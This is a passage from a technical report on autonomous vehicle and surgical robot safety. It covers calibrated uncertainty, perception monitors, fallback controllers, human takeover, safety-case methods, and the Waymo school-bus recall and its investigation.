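The theorem allows all the errors to fall on one group. If 5% of driving takes place in fog, a detector could be wrong in every foggy scene and still have 95% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method can fix this completely. Without assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees coverage for practically every individual input must produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average. The paper also proves that a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, requires ranges about as wide as those needed for 99.5% coverage overall.

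In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) found surgical software's errors concentrated where they matter most. Their software monitors a gallbladder removal and, before the first clip, either confirms the critical view of safety or prompts the surgeon to check again. They calibrated it to wrongly confirm at most 10% of the videos in which the view was insufficient, then tested it on 300 new videos. Three experts had rated each video.

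The software wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient videos, or 10.5%. But in the 39 disputed videos, where one of the three experts had thought the view sufficient, it wrongly confirmed eight, or 21%. The software gives its highest scores to the most convincing videos, so the permitted errors tend to fall on insufficient videos that the experts nearly accepted. Xiang and colleagues proved, for a model of how expert panels vote, that greater accuracy concentrates these errors further on such videos if the average error rate stays fixed.

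They then set a separate limit for disputed videos. The software wrongly confirmed only two of the 39, but the share of sufficient videos it confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%. The upper confidence bound on the error rate for disputed videos was still 15%, so the test doesn't show that the software meets the 10% target. About half of all confirmations were wrong, because most of the videos were insufficient. A robot that cut whenever the software confirmed the view would often cut without a sufficient view.

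### When conditions change

Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in testing and those in use, breaks exchangeability. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

A change of manoeuvre can have a similar effect. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) predicted where vehicles would be in six seconds using a model that assumes constant speed and direction. Ranges calibrated to cover 90% of vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning ones. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, so a new city isn't necessarily a larger shift than a new manoeuvre.

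Shifts can also make the ranges too cautious. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), ranges calibrated at low speeds covered 89.7% of low-speed cases and 99.8% of high-speed ones. The machine can cause the shift itself. If a planner leaves more room because of the ranges, other drivers react differently, and the calibration data no longer match their behavior. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) recalibrates repeatedly as the planner changes, until the ranges settle.

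### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each group, such as day and night. Each group then needs its own calibration data, and the machine has to identify which group it is in. Taylor and colleagues restored the 20% limit at night this way, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a planner to brake for. Their camera-based weather estimators also failed to single out fog. The detector was trained on everyday photos, so one trained on night driving should do better.

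Weighted conformal prediction uses the same likelihood ratios as importance sampling. If night driving rises from 10% of cases to 50%, each night case gets a weight of 5 and each day case a weight of 0.56. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that the method requires accurate ratios and an unchanged relationship between inputs and correct answers. A dirty lens changes that relationship because the same scene now produces a different image.

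Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) argues that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the real and assumed conditions. If the developer assumes 40% night driving and the truth is 50%, that distance is 0.1, and guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to 85%. Very large weights can make the threshold infinite. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) corrected for a changed mix of object types in real driving images. Even with the true weights, coverage fell short of 90%, probably because more than the mix had changed.

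Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method makes no assumption about the shift. After each case, it updates the error allowance:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.00475, which widens the next range. After T cases, the observed error rate is within about 191/T of the target, a bound that reaches one percentage point at 19,100 cases.

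This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A car that enters fog could be wrong 11 times in a row before the allowance falls below zero and the range becomes infinite. The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A car can get this for another vehicle's path by watching where that vehicle goes, but not for a pedestrian it never detected. A surgical robot may learn that it chose the wrong duct only after cutting it.

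A fourth repair widens every range to allow for any shift up to a size that somebody has to choose in advance. In the turning experiment, this restored average coverage to between 90% and 97%, but the radius of the range grew from 20 metres to between 30 and 37 metres.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor is meant to detect inputs unlike the perception network's training data, such as a carnival parade in the road. The network's own confidence is a poor guide to this. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) reports that image classifiers are often highly confident about unfamiliar images. One alternative is to train a second network to reproduce familiar images, and have the monitor raise an alarm when that network reproduces a new image badly.

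A developer can use conformal prediction to bound a monitor's false alarm rate. With 999 familiar scenes and a 1% limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold is the 990th smallest of the scenes' scores. The miss rate has no such bound, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. Testers can measure it only for the kinds of unfamiliar scenes they think of.

Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one. The monitor in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had an AUROC of 0.95 when its designers knew what the unfamiliar cases would look like and 0.895 when they didn't. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of familiar cases would miss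 50% of unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 0.95 and 71% at 0.895. If one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 95% of the alarms would be false even at the higher AUROC.

The same monitor also took time to detect a change, averaging 8.2 steps under the best conditions and 12.4 under the worst. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 11 to 17 metres before the alarm.

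Frequent false alarms can make a system more dangerous. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. When it identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited another second to brake because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. Agler lists the risk that users will reject an autonomous surgical system they distrust, which could happen if it keeps interrupting them.

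Asking for help can be a mild fallback. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) describes a system that asks the surgeon to clarify an instruction when a conformal test suggests that the instruction is ambiguous. The calibration used 120 examples, 60 in each of two groups, so the test couldn't support an error allowance below 1/61, or about 1.6%.

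### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine. Every cycle, a switching rule checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety if it took over in the next cycle. If it couldn't, the rule switches to the simple controller immediately.

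Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 22.5 metres, and a cycle of 0.1 seconds adds 1.5 metres, so the backup must take over at least 24 metres before an obstacle. If it must wait another second for a monitor to raise the alarm, the distance grows to 39 metres.

The switch can also respond to a learned prediction. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a fallback controller takes over when the learned controller's next movements look likely to make the robot spill a bottle. The team set the threshold for switching by applying conformal prediction to recorded spills. This limits the share of similar spills that the switch would miss, but not the share of other accidents.

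A verified backup helps only if a monitor activates it. Suppose the complex planner creates 10,000 dangerous situations in 100 million miles, the monitor misses 10% of them, and the backup fails in 1% of the rest. The monitor's misses cause 1,000 crashes and the backup's failures cause 90, for a total of 1,090. A perfect backup would reduce this only to 1,000, but halving the monitor's misses would reduce it to 595. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Like any supervisor, the backup also needs its own sensor, such as radar in addition to a camera.

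### Where it is safe to stop

A car can usually reduce the danger by stopping, but where it stops matters. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. Many cars can also need help at the same time. When a power cut knocked out the city's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars held up traffic as they waited at junctions for confirmation from remote staff.

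Surgery often has no safe fallback equivalent to a car pulling over at the kerb. A robot can safely hold still before its first cut, while the patient is anaesthetised, but not while an artery is bleeding.

| Situation | Possible fallback | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a quiet street with a blocked camera | Stop at the kerb | Small, if the other sensors can find a clear space |
| Car in a motorway lane | Continue to the hard shoulder on the remaining sensors | A rear-end crash if it stops in the lane |
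| Car in the path of an ambulance | Move aside, with remote help if necessary | Delay for the patient in the ambulance |
| Robot that has not yet clipped or cut | Hold still or withdraw | Longer anaesthesia |
| Robot with a clip half closed on an artery | Finish closing the clip, or hold the artery until a surgeon takes over | Bleeding if it lets go; injury if it is holding the wrong structure |
| Robot that has cut an unclipped artery | Press on the artery while a surgeon takes over | Blood hides the artery from the camera |

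The developer should therefore divide the operation into steps that each end in a stable state. Before each step, the robot checks that it can finish the step or hold the tissue safely, even if the camera or main power fails. Placing a clip this way might require a reserve battery and a force sensor in the jaws. Staff also need a way to open the jaws by hand if the robot freezes while gripping tissue.

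### How well people take back control

Drivers often take control within a few seconds but drive badly at first. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Takeovers were slower when drivers were holding a phone or looking at another task. Many of these experiments used urgent warnings. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator could take as long as they wanted, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

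UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for Level 3 driving on motorways, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a fallback manoeuvre, except in emergencies. A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 361 metres in that time and has to drive itself safely throughout, so the driver can't be the fallback for a perception error that needs a response within a second or two. In the Uber crash, the safety driver had been looking at a phone and began to steer only just before the impact.

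There is much less evidence about surgeons, because so few surgical robots act by themselves. Surgeons in the ROBODOC trial took over when the system failed, but the trial doesn't show how quickly they could take over in an emergency. Surgeons also have more time to respond when a robot is milling bone than when an artery is bleeding. If an operation with a robot like the da Vinci has to continue through an open incision, the surgeon must leave the console and put on a sterile gown and gloves while staff move the robot's arms out of the way.

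Limiting the speed of slow movements gives the surgeon time to intervene. If a surgeon takes one second to react, a tool moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 10 millimetres before it stops, compared with 1 millimetre at 1 millimetre per second. Scissors that close in a third of a second are too fast for this safeguard, so the surgeon has to approve the cut beforehand. Developers can test both safeguards by staging unannounced failures on phantoms late in long sessions, when the surgeon's attention has drifted. They should record how long the surgeon takes to notice the failure and to control the bleeding, and how many wrong cuts the surgeon approves.

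## Putting the evidence together in a safety case

A developer may have a proof about the controller, a measured error rate for the cameras and tests of how quickly people take over. Each supports only part of the claim that the machine is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that combines this evidence, and the UN rules for automated driving require one.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

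The argument starts with one broad claim, which the developer divides into narrower claims until a proof, test result or record can support each one directly. Many companies draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the notation's elements. The table applies these elements to an invented robot that removes gallbladders while a surgeon watches.

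| GSN element | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal (the claim) | The robot injures the main bile duct in fewer than 0.3% of operations |
| Context | Planned operations on adults, with a surgeon who can stop the robot |
| Strategy | Consider each way the robot could injure the duct |
| Justification | A hazard analysis explains why the list of causes is complete |
| Sub-goal | The scissors stay at least 2 millimetres from the duct until the surgeon approves a cut |
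| Assumption | The robot knows the distance between scissors and duct to within a millimetre |
| Solution (the evidence) | A machine-checked proof of the controller |

The strategy is often the weakest part. Arguing cause by cause works only if the list of causes is complete, and an argument tree can look complete even when a branch is missing. A reviewer should list the ways the duct could be injured before reading the developer's list.

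### UL 4600 and the driving companies

UL 4600 is the main American standard for the safety cases of machines that work without human supervision. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that the standard requires a safety case built from claims and provides long lists of prompts, which are topics for the developer to consider. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design. The scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add to the lists. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 without showing that its crash rate is below any particular number. The prompts mostly concern road vehicles, so a surgical team would have to write its own prompts about anatomy, bleeding and the supervising surgeon.

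Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, publishes an outline of its safety case. It divides the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe into five: they drive proficiently, they stay safe when something breaks, the company corrects the problems it finds, the vehicles cope with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy (Aurora, 2023). According to Future Transport-News' *The Lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, the full case for driverless trucks that customers own and run has about 550 claims, each assigned to a team that has to produce the evidence for it.

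Waymo organises its case around twelve criteria for releasing a new version of its software, set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). One compares the predicted crash rate with that of human drivers. Another tests how the software handles conflicts that other road users start, against a benchmark such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. Others cover hacking, blocked traffic and behaviour near pedestrians. Waymo has to argue that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it.

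At Waymo, the specialists responsible for each method report their results to a committee of senior leaders, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board can limit a new version to a certain number of miles or introduce it gradually. Waymo does not combine the results into one figure. Favarò and colleagues consider a full numerical total of the risks "not currently achievable". No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases.

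Judgement of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a future hacking attack. But Waymo's paper leaves out the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the board applied them strictly. A reviewer should ask what the targets were, when the company set them, and which results would have stopped the release. The company can also add up the risks it has measured and list the others separately.

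### AMLAS and the learned component

A safety case for a learned component needs evidence about its training data as well as its code. The University of York's method for this, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages. The developer defines the component's role, translates the machine's safety requirements into requirements for the network, justifies the data, trains the network, tests it on data that had no influence on training, and checks it again inside the finished machine.

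Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for stop signs. It must recognise a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of it, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. They replace these requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when something partly hides the sign. The developer must show that a network with this score meets all three original requirements.

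A per-frame accuracy of 95% doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or all fall on the same signs. If the detector recognises every sign except the one in 20 that is too faded, its average is still 95%, but a car that passes 50,000 stop signs in 100,000 miles would miss 2,500 of them. The developer should report results for each sign as well as for each frame.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has set the requirements correctly. AMLAS does not establish that they are strict enough, so the argument for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

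The most complete public example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its software and whole safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. AMLAS required 34 pieces of documentation, even for very simple operating conditions. The team found that simulated training images were particularly weak as examples of scenes without a pedestrian. One likely reason is that a simulator contains only the objects somebody put in it, whereas a real street is full of odd shapes that a detector might mistake for a person. The team also learned that choosing the formula for selecting among trained networks is a safety decision, because the formula determines how many false alarms the developer will accept to avoid missing a pedestrian.

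Paterson and colleagues describe applying AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest, because doctors and engineers had to agree on which treatments counted as unsafe before they could write requirements for the network. Clinical use of a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer exposed a hazard that nobody had listed. The software could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. A surgical robot that followed those markings would leave part of the tumour behind, even if the software detected every cancer.

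### Adding up the risks

Let H be the event that the machine causes harm in a given hour, and A the event that every assumption in the safety case holds. Then

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A)

The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm when all the assumptions hold, plus the chance that at least one fails. A flawless proof of a car's controller reduces the first term to zero. But if the proof assumes correct perception, and perception fails once in 10,000 hours, the bound is 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 1,000 times the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and improving the controller won't lower the bound. The developer has to improve perception, or show that at most one perception failure in 1,000 kills someone.

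If several assumptions could fail, the developer adds their separate chances, as in the risk budget for gallbladder surgery. Suppose the gallbladder robot's software wrongly confirms the critical view of safety in 1% of operations, and the surgeon fails to stop one of the resulting wrong cuts in ten. Suppose also that position errors lead to an injury in 0.05% of operations and heat from the cutting tool in another 0.05%. The total is

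1% × 0.1 + 0.05% + 0.05% = 0.2%

which leaves 0.1% of the 0.3% limit for causes that nobody has listed.

Each of these four numbers is an upper bound from a limited test. If each has 95% confidence, the total has only 80%, because any of the four could be wrong. A case that adds 20 bounds needs 99.75% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the total. If the tests have no failures, this raises the multiplier in the rule of three from 3 to 6, so each test only has to be twice as long.

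### Failures with a shared cause

Adding a second sensor seems to offer a much larger improvement. If a camera and a radar each fail in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. But suppose 1% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables the other too, such as thick slush on the front of the car. The probability is then

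0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

which is about 100 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so preventing more of the separate failures would barely help.

Measuring the shared fraction on the road is slow. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 camera failures during which the radar kept working. At one camera failure every 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours, as long as showing directly that the pair fails together less than once in a million hours. The developer can save time only by causing failures deliberately. It could blind the camera with low sun, spray and dirt on a test track, check the radar each time, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service.

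Mistakes about independence can also weaken the requirements for a learned component. Hawkins and colleagues allow a developer to set an easier requirement for a learned component if one without machine learning backs it up. The backup doesn't justify the easier requirement if the same fog makes both components fail.

A supervising surgeon is a backup of this kind. The estimate that the surgeon misses one wrong cut in ten has to come from operations in which the software is wrong. Those operations, like the disputed videos that Xiang and colleagues studied, are likely to have anatomy that confuses people too. If the surgeon misses half the wrong cuts instead of a tenth, the robot's total rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, twice the limit.

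### How sure to be of the argument

The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a case for 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is sound, and thinks the rate could be 10⁻⁴ if it isn't. The reviewer should then expect

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

deaths per hour, 11 times the claimed rate. For the doubt to add no more than 10⁻⁷, the reviewer would have to be 99.9% sure.

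Nobody has a reliable way to calculate that 99%. Researchers have proposed formulas that combine a reviewer's confidence in each claim into confidence in the conclusion. But *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The researchers who proposed the formulas usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment.

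Multiplying the confidences in the individual claims gives a misleading result. With 20 claims at 95% each, the product is 36%. If the developer splits every claim in two and the reviewer gives each half 95%, the product falls to 13%, although the evidence is the same. With 550 claims, as many as Aurora has, the product would be 0.4% even at 99% each.

Multiplication also assumes that the doubts are unrelated. If all 20 claims depend on the same simulator, and the only doubt is whether the simulator is accurate, the reviewer can be 95% sure of all of them together. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the reviewer can conclude only that the probability that all 20 claims are true is between 0% and 95%. Assuming that doubts are unrelated can also make the reviewer too confident, which is more dangerous. If two arguments for the same claim each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance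 that both are wrong is 1% if the doubts are unrelated, but it may be close to 10% if both arguments rely on that simulator.

It is more useful to record each doubt, along with the test that would settle it and the harm that would follow if it proved correct. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar practice at Waymo, a table with columns for each argument's limitations and for the alternatives the company rejected, with reasons. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on the doubts that could matter most. One open question about whether the radar detects pedestrians in slush may deserve more attention than 50 about document formats.

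### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when a hot pipe ignited leaking fuel. All 14 people on board died. In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013), who led the official inquiry, called it an accident waiting to happen. The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found that the case was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

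Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if there had never been such a fire, 30 years of flying would show only, with 95% confidence, that the fleet averaged no more than one every ten years. The aircraft were also getting older and flying more missions.

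Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis method, argues that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her objections. People whose task is to show that a machine is safe look for supporting evidence and may miss contrary evidence. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write.

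Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the objection that developers write them only at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. The bias would not disappear if developers stopped writing safety cases, because they would still want to release their product. A written argument at least gives an outsider specific statements to refute, but it helps only if somebody competent tries to refute them and has no reason to go easy on the developer.

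A team separate from the people who run the tests writes Waymo's safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, though all of them work for Waymo. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme. According to EVMagz, the audit used an industry guide to assessing safety cases and the assurance standard ISO 15026-2. Such an audit is good evidence that the company follows a recognised process, but it doesn't independently measure how often the cars crash.

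An outside reviewer who hopes for another contract also has a reason to approve. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the reviewer itself and charging the developer a fixed fee, whatever the verdict. It could also pay the reviewer a bonus for each serious fault found, and publish the reviewer's name with the report so that a careless approval would damage the reviewer's reputation.

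The developer should also pay a second team to argue that the machine is unsafe. That team needs access to the same data and the right to order tests. Draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let official assessors use the claims in a safety case to choose their own tests. They could start with the claim with the least evidence.

A regulator can test a reviewer by having deliberate errors, such as a wrong unit or a test from an older software version, inserted into a copy of the case. Suppose the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and nine genuine ones. The detection rate is 75%, so the case probably contains about 12 genuine errors, three of them still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, but a reviewer who finds only five of the 20 is clearly not good enough.

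### A reviewer's checklist

The checklist covers two hypothetical claims, that a driverless taxi causes fewer than one death per ten million hours and that the supervised gallbladder robot injures the main bile duct in fewer than 0.3% of operations. If the developer can't support an answer with evidence, the reviewer should refuse approval or ask for a narrower claim, such as one that covers fewer streets or requires closer supervision.

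| Question | Evidence for the taxi | Evidence for the surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| When does the claim apply? | A list of streets, speeds and weather limits, and tests showing that the car detects when it reaches them | A list of eligible patients, and tests showing that the robot stops when it finds excluded anatomy |
| Why is this limit low enough? | Death rates for careful drivers on the same streets, separately for passengers and pedestrians | Injury rates for surgeons treating similar patients, separately for low- and high-risk groups |
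| Which hazards are missing? | The reviewer's own list, checked against crashes of other fleets, including harm after the first impact | A list by surgeons outside the company, checked against reported complications |
| How often do the proof's assumptions fail? | Logs of missed obstacles, tyre grip and how hard other cars brake | Measured errors in tool and duct position while the tissue moves |
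| Do the main system and its backup fail together? | Radar results during every natural or deliberate camera failure | Surgeons' decisions in staged cases where the software is wrong |
| Do the tests resemble real use? | Shares of night, rain and busy junctions in testing and in the planned service | Shares of inflamed gallbladders and unusual ducts in the trial and in the hospitals that will use the robot |
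| What does the simulator miss? | Matched simulated and track tests, with a bound on missed failures | Matched simulated and physical tests, with a bound on missed failures |
| Is there a safe way out at every moment? | Sensor and power failures staged in motorway lanes, at junctions and in front of an ambulance | Camera and power failures staged with a clip half closed and during bleeding |
| Did the developer test the version it will release? | Results from the final network on the car's own computer | Results from the final network with the robot's own camera and instruments |
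| What evidence counts against the claim? | Every crash and failed test, with its cause and the repair | Every injury, surgeon's veto and abandoned operation, with follow-up after discharge |
| Could the reviewers afford to say no? | Their contracts, the planted errors they found and the doubts they left open | The same records, and any payments from the manufacturer to the surgeons involved |

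## Keeping the claim valid after release and software changes

A safety case covers one version of the software, used in certain places or on certain patients, among people who behave as they did during the tests. Any of these can change. Developers update the software, a taxi service expands to a city with snow, and a hospital starts using its robot on emergency cases. People also adapt to the machine. Pedestrians may step out more readily in front of cars that always brake, and a surgeon who has watched a robot make 500 correct cuts may pay less attention to the next one.

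In August 2025 an update to Waymo's taxis introduced a dangerous fault. More than a year later, federal investigators are still trying to find out whether the repair worked.

### The Waymo school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, these features began causing some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they were in its way and drive on.

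On 22 September, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, near students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

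The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin school district to check the cameras on its own buses. None of its drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the district told Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that by 20 November it had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined.

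Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The violations continued. On 1 December a Waymo passed an Austin bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Another Waymo passed a bus on 12 January 2026, for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the car stopped correctly and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No",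 and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency has not concluded that the fix failed. It keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

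### How to tell whether a repair worked

Investigators need to know which software each car was running. The Austin school district complained that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had said that updates were in place. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before the last car received the fix. The five violations may therefore have involved cars without the fix, so they are stronger evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early than that the fix didn't work.

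The later violations are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 violations in Austin by mid-January, five more than in November. If schools were closed for three of the weeks in between, we would expect about eight more at the old rate of 1.5 a week. Even without the fix, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five or fewer, so the Austin count alone doesn't show that the fix made any difference.

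The fact that most of NHTSA's incidents came after the fix does not prove that the fix failed, either. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, and the query came 50 weeks after it. If the cars drove equally far every week and the fix removed 80% of violations, slightly more violations would still have happened after the fix than before. But if the violations stopped in March, when Waymo says the citations did, those after the fix happened within about 19 weeks. If they were still the majority, the fix cut the weekly rate by about half at best.

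Waymo could have set a target in advance. At 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would have been enough to show some improvement with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the fix removed at least 90% of violations would have taken 20 school weeks without one, more than half a school year.

Staged tests are quicker, but they have to include the situations that cause the fault. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests, and two or three more violations followed. A car that fails at one stopped bus in 100 still has a 55% chance of completing 60 staged encounters without a failure. A parking lot also lacks the traffic and the remote assistant that contributed to the January incident. Showing that the software fault is fixed doesn't establish that the car won't pass a stopped school bus for some other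 reason.

Until a company has verified a repair, it can restrict where and when its machines operate. Waymo did this for two other faults in 2026. After cars drove into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, before it had a software remedy, according to NHTSA. When its cars had trouble around construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving, and started lifting the restriction nine days after it began installing an update. Similarly, pausing service near Austin's schools would have let Waymo find out whether the fix worked without children present.

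Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Human drivers commit nearly all of the school district's violations, which number a little over 7,000 a year. But a fair comparison requires the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered, and NHTSA had to ask the company for that figure. A company can correct every car in its fleet at once, but this is an advantage only if the correction works. An assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning".

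### Sixty weeks of driving for every version

Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires slightly less than 300 million miles without a death. At 5 million miles a week, a fleet would need 60 weeks to cover 300 million miles, and most software versions don't last that long. Waymo's faulty release and the release that repaired it were 11 weeks apart. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would cover 55 million miles in that time. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on its death rate would be 5.5 per 100 million miles, five times the American rate.

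A bigger fleet would collect the miles faster. According to reports in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. If the larger fleet drove 25 million miles a week, it would cover 300 million miles in 12 weeks, but a new fault would also be in five times as many vehicles.

A developer can measure common harms again for each version. At Waymo's past rate, 55 million miles would include about 37 injury crashes, enough to estimate the new version's rate to within about a third. Deaths are too rare to measure this way, so the developer has to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

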